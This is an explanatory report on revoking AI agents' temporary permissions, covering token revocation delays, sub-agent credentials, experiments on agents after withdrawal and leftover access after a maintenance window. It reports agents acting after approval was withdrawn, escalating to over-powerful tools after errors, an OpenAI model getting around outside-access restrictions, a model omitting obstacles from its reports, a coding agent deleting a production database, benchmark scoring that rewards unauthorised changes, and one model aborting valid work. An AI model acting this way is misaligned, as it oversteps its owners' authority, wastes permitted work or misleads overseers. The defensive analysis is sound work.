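Microsoft issues longer-lived tokens when it can use events to revoke them early. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports token lifetimes of up to 28 hours in CAE sessions, compared with a default of one hour for applications that don't support CAE, and says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is less sure that longer lifetimes are a good thing, because the argument depends on how applications behave. A service that ignores the events could accept a revoked token for more than a day.

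An agent often signs in as an application, without a human user. Microsoft has extended continuous access evaluation (CAE) to some of these application identities. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or deleted identity can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, within minutes rather than after 60 to 90 minutes. The application has to request the feature, and scope and licensing limits apply.

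### Reaching the sub-agents

Suppose the maintenance agent has handed part of its work to two sub-agents. One has a credential for reading the backup records, and the other has a credential for rebuilding indexes on a single table. These narrower credentials limit what each sub-agent can do, but the engineer now has three credentials to withdraw and may know of only one.

Whether the sub-agents lose access with their parent depends on how the issuer made their credentials. If each credential refers to the parent's grant and the database checks that grant at every use, cancelling the grant ends all three. If the issuer gave each sub-agent an independent, self-contained token, cancelling the parent's grant doesn't affect those tokens. A 60-minute token issued at 02:39 works until 03:39, even though the engineer withdrew the parent's role at 02:40. Capping the sub-agent's token at the parent's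 expiry time of 04:00 doesn't help, because the token already expires before then.

AWS's portal produces both kinds. When a user signs out, connected applications lose their sessions within about 30 minutes, when they next try to refresh. Role sessions continue for as long as their own settings allow, which can be 12 hours. AWS designed them this way so that signing out wouldn't interrupt long-running operations. This is reasonable when an engineer closes a laptop during a backup, but dangerous when the engineer is trying to stop an agent. A safer design would separate emergency withdrawal from signing out, and end the dependent sessions only in an emergency.

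Agents sometimes give a sub-agent a copy of their own credential. Revoking that credential disables every copy at once, which makes a complete withdrawal easy. But the sub-agent can do everything its parent can, and the engineer can't cut off one without the other.

Withdrawing a permission can take longer to affect dependent credentials if each level relies on the one above. For example, if there are three levels and each stores the result from the level above for one minute, the lowest may accept a withdrawn permission for up to three minutes. If every level checks directly with the issuer, the maximum delay falls to one minute, but the issuer has to handle more requests.

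The issuer can reach every sub-agent only if it has a record of who gave which permissions to whom. Surapani and colleagues represent this as a delegation graph, in which authority should become narrower at each step. The graph branches when an agent creates several helpers and merges when a helper works for more than one agent. A shared helper should lose only the permissions that came from the withdrawn grant, so the record has to show which grant each permission came from.

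Many organisations don't have such a record. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine*, observe that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains. The trust relationships in these chains are rarely verified cryptographically, and responsibility for them is rarely clearly assigned. The paper describes a model that records every delegation as a separate, verifiable link. With that record, an issuer could follow the links from the maintenance agent and cancel everything below it. The issuer would have to stop new delegations first, since a sub-agent could otherwise create another helper after the search had passed it. AWS's 30-second margin addresses a similar race condition.

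### How many actions fit into the delay?

The exposure from a slow withdrawal is a simple product:

calls after the decision = calls per minute × revocation delay in minutes

An agent that makes 40 calls a minute can make 600 during a 15-minute delay. If it has four sub-agents working at the same rate, the total is 3,000.

| Revocation delay | Calls at 40 a minute |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 200 |
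| 15 minutes | 600 |
| 90 minutes | 3,600 |
| 12 hours | 28,800 |
| 28 hours | 67,200 |

These are upper limits, because the agent may finish or stop by itself. The formula also shows that limiting the rate of changes works as well as withdrawing the permission sooner. If the database accepts only four changes a minute from the maintenance role, a 15-minute delay allows 60 changes, as many as 40 calls a minute would produce in 90 seconds.

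#### Short lifetimes or fast signals?

An issuer can shorten the delay by issuing short-lived tokens and refusing to renew them, or by sending revocation signals for long-lived ones. With five-minute tokens, the agent can make at most 200 calls after the decision to withdraw its permission, and an average of 100 if the decision comes at a random point in the token's life. The issuer must issue 24 tokens over the shop's two-hour window, which is little work for one agent but much more for a company with a hundred thousand users.

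Signals look better as long as they arrive. Suppose they take one minute, which allows 40 calls, and the tokens last 28 hours. If p is the share of signals that fail, then:

average delay = (1 − p) × signal delay + p × average remaining life

The average remaining life is 14 hours, or 840 minutes. If one signal in a hundred fails, the average delay is about 9.4 minutes, or 376 calls, and the worst case is 67,200 calls. The average delay is as short as with five-minute tokens only if no more than about one signal in 560 fails. These figures overstate the danger for a well-watched system, because they assume that a runaway agent keeps calling and that nobody notices the failure. There is still a case for combining the two methods, because if the shop sends signals and also limits its tokens to five minutes, a lost signal adds at most four minutes.

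#### What the count leaves out

The revocation delay starts when somebody decides to act, which may be long after the problem began. In a 2026 survey by Delinea, a company that sells access-control software, 55% of organisations took at least a day to detect that an AI agent or tool had gone outside its scope. An agent making 40 calls a minute would make 57,600 calls in a day. Cutting the revocation delay from 15 minutes to one would prevent only 560 calls, so faster detection matters far more for those organisations.

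Some calls also carry more risk than others. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles* summarises Delinea's account of an incident at a company named PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent in a test environment hit a credential error, found an unrelated key and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. At 40 calls a minute, an agent makes six calls in that time. No revocation method described here would have been fast enough, even if an engineer had been watching.

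### When nobody withdraws the access

All these delays apply only once a person or program starts the withdrawal. In the Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some revoked permissions on a schedule, left credentials active until an audit, or relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. All worked at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff, so the results don't describe small firms. Delinea sells just-in-time authorization, so a large gap is good for its business. The answers are also the leaders' own accounts of their systems. An organisation in the 42% may still use tokens that expire after an hour, which would limit the exposure even if permissions aren't removed when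 the session ends.

Clubic reports that in half of the cases in the survey, the agent worked with the rights of the person who launched it. Withdrawing those rights early is awkward because disabling the account also locks out the employee, and an engineer who knows this may hesitate when speed matters. An agent with its own identity is easier to cut off.

The sales software company Salesloft offered an AI chat agent named Drift, which customers connected to the Salesforce accounts where they kept customer records. Kovalsky recounts that in August 2025 attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens carried the same broad, standing access that Drift used for its own work, and customers rarely reviewed it. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory the following month.

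The theft didn't depend on anything the AI model did, although Kovalsky, whose employer sells security products, uses the case to argue for tighter control of agents. The attackers had the tokens themselves, so somebody had to invalidate those tokens to stop them. Ending Drift's sessions or shutting down the agent wouldn't have worked. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the attackers lacked the matching refresh tokens, since a thief with a refresh token can keep requesting new access until the issuer revokes that token.

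The attackers then searched the stolen data for more credentials. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any they found, because those credentials belonged to other systems and each had to be revoked separately.

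## What do agents do when permission is withdrawn during a task?

An agent that loses its elevated role partway through a task can stop, look for a permitted way to finish, or carry on as before. What it does depends heavily on whether it is told that the permission is gone. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models in the same work that produced the commit-time check.

### A withdrawal in the middle of a task

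In each of eighteen tasks, an agent had to read records, prepare a change and write it to a service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held. After the agent's first preparation or write step finished, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as the version of a record.

In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, the result of the preparation step included a factual statement of what had changed. In the third condition, the agent could use a status tool at any time, but nothing prompted it to. Each task ran with two different changes in each condition, for a total of 36 runs per model. The services in these runs didn't check whether approval was still in force before writing, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent an unauthorised write.

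The table shows how often each model completed its task through an unauthorised change. The figures are out of 36 unless the table gives another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs with a status check after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
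| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic, the model's provider, blocked some of its requests under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work. Across the whole study, these blocks affected 107 of Fable's 288 runs. They affected every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are a skewed sample. In 90 of the 107, the block came before the step that triggered the change, so these blocks don't show that Fable noticed a withdrawal.

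#### What a notice does

GPT, Sonnet and Fable completed most tasks without authority when they received no signal that permission had been withdrawn, but the three completed only one in total when they received a notice. General caution doesn't explain the difference, because GPT and Sonnet also completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed.

The notice had less effect on the other two models, partly because of timing. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions, Qwen had sent the write with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice arrived before any write. With the notice, unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32.

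There were no unauthorised completions in 36 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the runs cover only eighteen artificial tasks. Every agent also had the rule in its instructions. An agent whose prompt doesn't mention approvals might pay less attention to a notice that an approval has ended.

#### What a status tool does

The status tool worked well for GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet obeyed every notice but checked the tool in only 12 runs, so it missed most withdrawals. Qwen never checked after a change.

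An agent that has just confirmed its approval has no obvious reason to check again a moment later. For the online shop, telling the agent in its next tool result that the role has ended would be safer than relying on it to ask.

Neither method replaces enforcement, because permission can be withdrawn after the agent's last read. When the same tasks ran on services that checked authority at the commit point, the services applied no unauthorised changes. That result follows from the design, since the services enforced the same rule that the experiment used to label each change. The services also refused no valid writes in runs where nothing had changed.

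#### Too much caution

A model can also stop when it should continue. In a simpler experiment with 54 artificial tasks, Santos-Grueiro gave each model the result of a validity check and asked it to commit or abort, with no chance to investigate. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 changes that the check had marked invalid. GPT committed 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid changes, saying it needed to check them again. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes and 22 of the 54 valid ones.

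GPT's low rate of unauthorised changes in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that it can tell valid permissions from invalid ones. The service tasks are more informative because the agents had tools to investigate and a reason to finish the work.

### Acting on a withdrawal the agent can't see

In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the change affected the approval itself or the agent's right to continue that branch of the work, and the agent couldn't detect either change with its ordinary tools. An agent that completed one of those tasks broke the rule without any way of knowing it, as a careful human engineer who hadn't heard about the withdrawal would have. The high counts in the silent condition therefore don't necessarily show that agents ignore limits on their permissions.

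In the other 14 cases, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the records again. GPT still completed the task without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 runs it answered. This failure to check again is a real weakness, but it is different from deciding to defy the owner.

Evidence of intent would have to show at least that the agent knew about the withdrawal before it acted. The matched pairs come closer to showing this because the agent had already received the notice, but Gemma's eight unauthorised completions could still reflect a misreading of it. An investigator at the shop who finds a change made at 04:10 should first establish when the agent received notice of the 04:00 expiry. If it never did, the fault lies in the notification and in the database that accepted the change.

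### What agents do after a refusal

A refused agent may still have a legitimate way to finish its task. In 42 of the enforced runs for each model, the agent could regain authority by renewing an outdated fact, completing a missing step or correcting the request. GPT recovered in 30 of these runs, Fable in 29 (every run its provider answered), Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In another 66 runs per model, the owner had withdrawn the authority without offering a replacement, so the only correct response was to stop.

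Santos-Grueiro also tested longer coding tasks with the OpenHands toolkit. The agent had to fix one of two old bugs in a public software project, test the fix and publish it to production. Each model attempted both tasks twice in each condition. In the relevant runs, the owner silently revoked the production approval after the agent had read it.

When the release service checked only that the target was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all twelve runs. When it also checked the grant, they never published to production after a revocation. In eleven of twelve runs, they instead used a separate approval to publish to a staging system, where software is tried out before release. In the remaining run, the agent stopped.

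The release instructions told the agents to use staging if they lost approval for production. The eleven runs therefore show that the agents could follow a planned fallback, but not whether they would have found a safe alternative by themselves. The instructions also named a command for checking the approval, but none of the three models used it before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the coding work, even when nothing had changed, so their results show little about how they handle a refusal.

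The experiment didn't include a visible revocation without a grant check, so it can't show whether a notice alone would have kept the agents out of production. It does support giving an agent a permitted place to save unfinished work. The shop could let its agent save proposed changes to a test copy after 04:00, so that the night's work is kept when the agent loses the role.

### Scores that ignore permission

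In the OpenHands tasks, every version of the code that the three models published passed its tests, including the twelve unauthorised releases. A test suite checks whether the software works, so it can't detect whether the agent had permission to release it.

The same problem affects τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for agents. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (changing an address, processing a return and cancelling an order) and added an approval that the account owner could revoke. When the owner revoked it just before the agent's first change, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made an unauthorised change in all twelve runs. The official scorer compares only the final state of the database, so it gave all twelve full credit. Qwen's single unauthorised change also received full credit.

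A company that chooses an agent by task success alone can't tell whether it respects a withdrawal of permission. An agent that correctly refuses leaves the database unchanged, which counts as a failure, so an agent that ignores the withdrawal can score higher. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation alongside task success. In the τ-bench runs where a status query revealed the revocation, every agent that saw the notice withheld the change.

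### When a tool fails

To the agent, losing permission may look like an ordinary tool failure. A database might return "access denied", or an error that doesn't mention permission. How the agent reacts to errors therefore matters, particularly if it still has access to a more powerful tool.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which six of eleven models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Each of the test's 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools are ordinary, and three have broader powers or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and it can either use the normal personnel system or skip validation by writing directly to the employee database.

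The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permission. The agent then has up to five turns to retry, try another tool or stop. In the study, a choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate of such choices, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

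*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) also ran the same scenarios without failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of them, compared with 56.6% that counted as over-privileged when the first calls failed. Most of this model's over-privileged tool use is therefore a reaction to errors.

The percentages depend on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, where, after its first error, it often called tools that didn't exist. A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios in the second study, but it completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which may be what the owner of a production database wants.

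#### Labels, instructions and training

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether it helps to label every tool description with how powerful the tool is, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the label cut the over-privileged rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, because the agent mostly tried the other ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway.

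Results improved when the model was also told to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. With both the label and the instruction, it completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither. It still used a powerful tool in 39.3%. The labels resemble the visible prices in elastic least privilege, but the agents had no budget and weren't charged, so the experiment doesn't test whether charges would lead them to give permissions back early.

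General safety training may not help. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at tool choice reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0%.

The agent had access to every tool throughout these scenarios, so neither study tests what happens when permission is withdrawn. They do suggest two precautions for the shop. When the maintenance role ends, the database should return a message that clearly gives the reason, so that the agent doesn't treat the refusal as a fault to work around. The agent also shouldn't have access to a stronger tool, because telling it not to use one won't always work.

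### Persistence in newer models

The experiments above are short, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. In one case, staff had told it to share its results only on an internal channel. It also had a public benchmark's instructions to post results on GitHub, and it got around restrictions on outside access to do so.

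OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access after further training and with closer monitoring. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent that reads "this role ends at 04:00" at the start of a long job may give the limit less weight hours later. OpenAI reported this itself and didn't say how often the model exceeded its instructions.

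In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model for a related reason. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with permission. Sonnet showed the opposite weakness, obeying every notice but recovering from fewer than half of the refusals it could have resolved.

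The two OpenAI cases show that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle, which is a reason to test time-limited roles directly. Neither case is such a test, and OpenAI hasn't described giving either model an elevated role, ending it during a task and measuring the response.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which compares the new model with the older GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but the new one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that fixed tests, including tests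 of whether a model exceeds its granted rights, cover only known risks and that models can adapt to them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

Even when enforcement works, an agent would cause trouble by leaving the obstacles it met out of its report. Suppose the shop's database refuses the last three maintenance tasks after 04:00, and the agent's morning summary mentions only the nine it finished. The engineer may think all twelve are done, so the shop needs to compare the summary with the database's record of refusals.

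## What can remain after the permission has ended?

At 03:10, the maintenance agent creates a database account so that a test script can log in. At 04:00, the agent's two-hour elevated role ends on time, and the database rejects its next request. The new account still works, and because it has its own password and no end date, it could give access for years.

Persistence is any access, process or stored instruction that remains usable after the permission that allowed it has ended. MITRE uses the word more narrowly in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods, for the ways an intruder keeps access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An agent can leave the same things behind without an intruder, because nobody told it to clean up.

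### Six kinds of leftover

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence in agents, including unfinished tasks, stored memories and authority that outlives the original interaction, and recommends reporting on each one separately. Separate reporting suits a maintenance window because each kind of leftover comes from a different permission and appears in a different place. The names in the third column come from ATT&CK and from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

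| What remains | Permission that made it possible | MITRE's name | Where a defender finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, keys and role assignments | Managing identities or permissions | Create Account; Account Manipulation | The identity system's lists |
| Scheduled jobs | Writing to a scheduler | Scheduled Task/Job | The scheduler's list, with each job's creator and identity |
| Running processes and open connections | Starting programs or logging in | Create or Modify System Process, for background services | Lists of processes and database sessions, with start times |
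| Changed configuration | Editing settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration, for the agent's own settings | A comparison with the approved version |
| Copied data | Reading data and writing it elsewhere | None under persistence, unless the copy contains a credential | Storage inventories and export logs |
| Instructions in an agent's memory | Writing to memory, or to files the agent reads later | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory records and saved files, by creation time |

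Open database connections can outlast the permission and are easy to overlook. Many databases check a credential when a connection opens but not for each later query, so a connection opened at 03:58 may still accept changes at 04:10, after the role has ended. The database has to close the role's connections when the role ends.

Background work can also continue after the session that started it. In *Richard* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for phones, ending the voice session doesn't cancel background tasks, and cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already written to other services. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that when a user resumes a session with a coding agent, the agent doesn't inherit the earlier permission mode, but its scheduled tasks remain. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code end an agent team's processes and remove its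 configuration when a session closes, but keep the task list on disk so that a resumed session can continue.

Configuration changes can weaken controls tomorrow night as well as tonight. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's standing instructions, knowledge sources and tool settings, including changes that disable a requirement for human approval.

### The backup job

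Maintenance is supposed to leave things behind. A rebuilt index and a security update both remain after 04:00, but unlike the test account, they don't let anyone into the database. If a leftover lets a person or program do something after the window that they couldn't do before, it needs approval from someone with the authority to approve lasting access.

A backup job is a harder case. Suppose one of the twelve tasks is to schedule a backup for 05:00 every night. The job has to run after the window and read every table, so completing the task leaves lasting access as well as a lasting result. If the job uses the agent's temporary credential, it fails at 05:00. If the agent instead stores an administrator password in the job, the backup works, but anyone who can edit the job now controls the production database.

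The job needs its own identity. AWS describes this as routine, since a job that moves data into storage needs a role with permission to do so. At the shop, an engineer could create an identity that can only read the tables and add files to one storage area. The approval would name the job, its schedule and that identity. The agent could register the job, but it couldn't log in as the job's identity or edit the script after 04:00.

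The restriction on editing the script is easy to miss, but without it, an agent could use its ordinary permissions to change the script and gain access to everything the job can read. The backup files need a similar restriction, because an agent that can read them during the day can read every customer record without accessing the database.

### Access that depends on another grant

Somebody also has to know whose authority the backup job relies on. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which an agent schedules an authorised data export and the organisation then withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. The export should not run if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may proceed if the organisation had also granted it to the agent directly. Before the withdrawal, both situations look the same in a list of who can do what.

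The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. For N people and agents below the owner, Choi and colleagues prove that one pattern of access can conceal at least this many situations that require different decisions later:

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

With ten people and agents, 2^45 (about 35 trillion) different sets of grants can produce the same list of who has access today. In the proof, the ten form a chain in which each grants access to the next, so all of them have access. There are 45 possible extra grants that skip links in the chain. None of them changes who has access today, but each could preserve somebody's access after another grant ends. The shop has to record who granted each permission as well as who holds it, but this takes little storage, since 45 bits are enough to record which of the extra grants exist.

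What remains also depends on the rule for withdrawing grants. Under one rule in the paper, withdrawing a grant deletes every grant that depended on it. Under another, the dependent grants stay on file but stop working until the withdrawn grant returns. The second rule is dangerous for a nightly window, because a role assignment that the agent made on Monday would stop working at 04:00 and start again at 02:00 on Tuesday, when the agent got its role back.

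The issuer should keep this record, because an agent working from a summary may get it wrong. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. When the models saw only an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) long, each answered both cases correctly in no more than 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied its decision on the request, they answered both correctly in 15 or 16 pairs. The second result mostly shows that the models can follow an answer they are given, which is all the shop needs them to do.

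### Limiting what the role can create

The simplest defence is to leave identity management out of the temporary role. An agent that rebuilds indexes doesn't need to create accounts, issue keys or assign roles.

Microsoft applies a limit of this kind to every agent identity in Entra. Even an administrator can't give an agent the Global Administrator or User Administrator role, or permission to manage all applications or all user accounts. For Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that the company classes as dangerous or critical. Many of the 944 may be harmless, so the ratio means little, but those six justify checking which permissions Entra blocks before relying on the limit.

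Roles for managing agents need the same scrutiny. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) describes a fault that let people with an agent-management role take over other applications' identities as well.

#### Permission boundaries

Sometimes an agent does have to create an identity. A permission boundary sets the most that an identity can do, whatever other permissions somebody attaches to it. As AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains, the boundary grants nothing by itself. An action has to fall within both the identity's own policy and its boundary:

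effective permissions = policy ∩ boundary

In AWS's example, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users, but only if each new user has a particular boundary. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. He adds it and the second attempt succeeds. Zhang's own boundary prevents him from removing boundaries or editing the policies that define them.

The protection has gaps. Zhang can create a user who reaches storage that he can't reach himself, so María is in effect trusting him with that storage. A policy attached directly to a resource can sometimes grant access that the boundary doesn't mention, unless the boundary explicitly denies it. Boundaries also set no time limit, so with one in place, the test account from 03:10 would have fewer permissions but would still exist the next morning.

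#### Owners, expiry dates and disposable machines

Everything the agent creates should therefore have a named owner and an expiry date. The test account could expire at 04:00, while the backup job might come up for review after 90 days. An owner matters because people hesitate to delete an unexplained account when something important may depend on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually undetected. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

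*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter option that lets users require an agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points to all disappear once the task is complete. This option would suit one-off repairs better than the shop's nightly backup, which it would delete if applied without exceptions.

A disposable work environment removes leftovers on the agent's own machine. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test system that runs each agent session in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The system stops the session after 180 seconds by default and then removes the container. It keeps only the session's metadata, the agent's transcript, the list of available tools and a log of the calls its programs made to the operating system. The same arrangement at the shop would delete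 scripts and cached credentials, but not an account in the production database.

### Comparing the system before and after

Any of these limits can fail, so the shop also needs to check what changed. A program can list the accounts, jobs, connections and settings at 01:55, and list them again once the role has ended. It then sets aside the changes that somebody approved:

unexplained changes = differences between the lists − changes named in the approval

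The lists have to cover contents as well as names, because an edited backup script keeps its old name. They also have to show what has disappeared, such as a logging rule. OWASP recommends related measures, including monitoring role changes and taking snapshots of an agent's memory so it can be rolled back if something looks wrong.

The comparison misses some of the agent's actions. An account that the agent created at 02:20 and deleted at 02:50 appears in neither list, and copying a customer table leaves the table unchanged. Only records made during the window can reveal these actions, and the records are useful only if the agent can't edit them. A colleague's unrelated change will also appear as unexplained until somebody accounts for it, so the method works best when little else changes overnight.

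### What the agent has already read

Ending a permission stops the agent from reading more, but doesn't remove what it has read. If the agent opened a customer record at 03:30, the text may still be in its context at 04:10. The agent could then copy the record into a public message without using its old role.

Elastic least privilege takes into account the permissions an agent held earlier in its session. Session properties are "sticky", meaning they persist after the permission ends. A session that has held sensitive data therefore stays marked, and sub-agents inherit the mark.

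In the simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent asks at minute 96 to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository. It can still read private code at that point, and the issuer refuses. The issuer refuses again when the agent repeats the request at minute 125, about 15 minutes after losing its private access. A check of current permissions alone would have found no sensitive data by then, although the private code could still be in the agent's context.

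#### The cost to honest work

The rule treats the whole session as sensitive, regardless of what the agent is trying to send. Suppose the shop's agent reads product reviews, which strangers write, and then looks at customer records to diagnose a slow query. It can't then send the database vendor a fault report, even if the report contains only an error code.

Starting a new session helps only if the new session doesn't need the same mixture of material. Otherwise, Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an owner approve the individual action, or that trusted software prepare a cleaned version of the material for a separate session. Someone at the shop could approve a fixed form for fault reports, with fields for the error code and software version but none for free text. This form would allow routine reports but not an unusual one that needs a longer explanation.

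Sticky properties also can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated person or program. They rely on the agent's context, memory and caches all disappearing when the session ends, but many agents are designed to keep some of this information.

### What the agent remembers next time

Pirch and colleagues describe a general architecture in which the runtime retrieves relevant long-term memories for each new event and adds them to the model's prompt. A note that the agent saved during Monday's window can therefore reappear in the prompt on Thursday, in a session with no record of having held sensitive data. To keep the protection, the memory system could label each note with the properties of the session that wrote it and apply the same labels to any session that reads it.

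Notes can also carry instructions. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attempts to make lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through its memory or an earlier conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) shows that an ordinary saved file can carry an instruction into a later session, even when none of the first session's conversation carries over. In its example, the attacker controls add-ons that the agent uses in both sessions.

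An outdated memory can also be harmful. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy required a single reviewer to approve a software release, and the new one prohibited such a release. The main experiment used nine scenarios and nine models, and the researchers made sure that any system that kept the old policy had marked it as withdrawn.

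Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy by default, and mem0 did so after the researchers changed one setting. On those two systems, agents acted on the old policy in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the agents to disregard outdated policies reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Removing withdrawn records before the agents saw them reduced it to zero.

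That filter depends on the memory system detecting the withdrawal. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old one as withdrawn in four of nine scenarios, and three other systems never did. Guessing which policy is newer is also risky. An early version of the researchers' own safeguard relied on the order of search results, and on one system it hid the current policy and kept the old one.

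A stale memory doesn't give the shop's agent any access after 04:00 if the database enforces the end of the role. The memory becomes dangerous at 02:00 the next night, when the agent has the role again and can act on it.

Deleting a note may not be enough either. Restoring a backup from Monday, for example, could bring back a customer record deleted on Tuesday. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends running the same test queries before deletion, after it, and again after restoring the memory from a backup.

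### Closing the window at 04:00

At 04:00, the issuer ends the role, the database closes the role's connections, and the runtime discards the agent's context. The shop should wait until no system accepts the old credential before starting the comparison, since the agent could otherwise create something after the second list is made. If the clocks may differ by two minutes, the shop might start the comparison at 04:05.

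A checking program makes the comparison under its own read-only identity, which the agent can't use. The on-call engineer reviews whatever the program can't match to the approval. The findings below are invented to show how the check would work.

| Comparison | Who makes it | Finding at 04:05 | Effect on the next window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credentials, including any held by sub-agents, against the database | Program | The database refuses them all | None |
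| Accounts, keys and role assignments against the 01:55 list | Program, then engineer | An unapproved account from 03:10 | Blocked until the engineer disables it and finds out how the agent created it |
| Scheduled and queued jobs against the approval | Program | A new backup job with the approved script, schedule and identity | None |
| Open connections and processes against the 01:55 list | Program | One connection from 03:58 | Blocked if the program can't close it |
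| Settings against the 01:55 list | Program, then engineer | Query logging is off | Blocked until the engineer restores it and reviews the gap |
| Exports and storage logs against the approval | Engineer | No unapproved copies | None |
| New memory notes against the shop's rules on what the agent may keep | Program, then engineer | One note contains a customer's address | Blocked until the engineer deletes it and confirms that searches no longer return it |

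Deleting the account is not enough. If the maintenance role is not supposed to be able to create accounts, either the policy is wrong or the agent used another identity, and the same thing could happen the following night.

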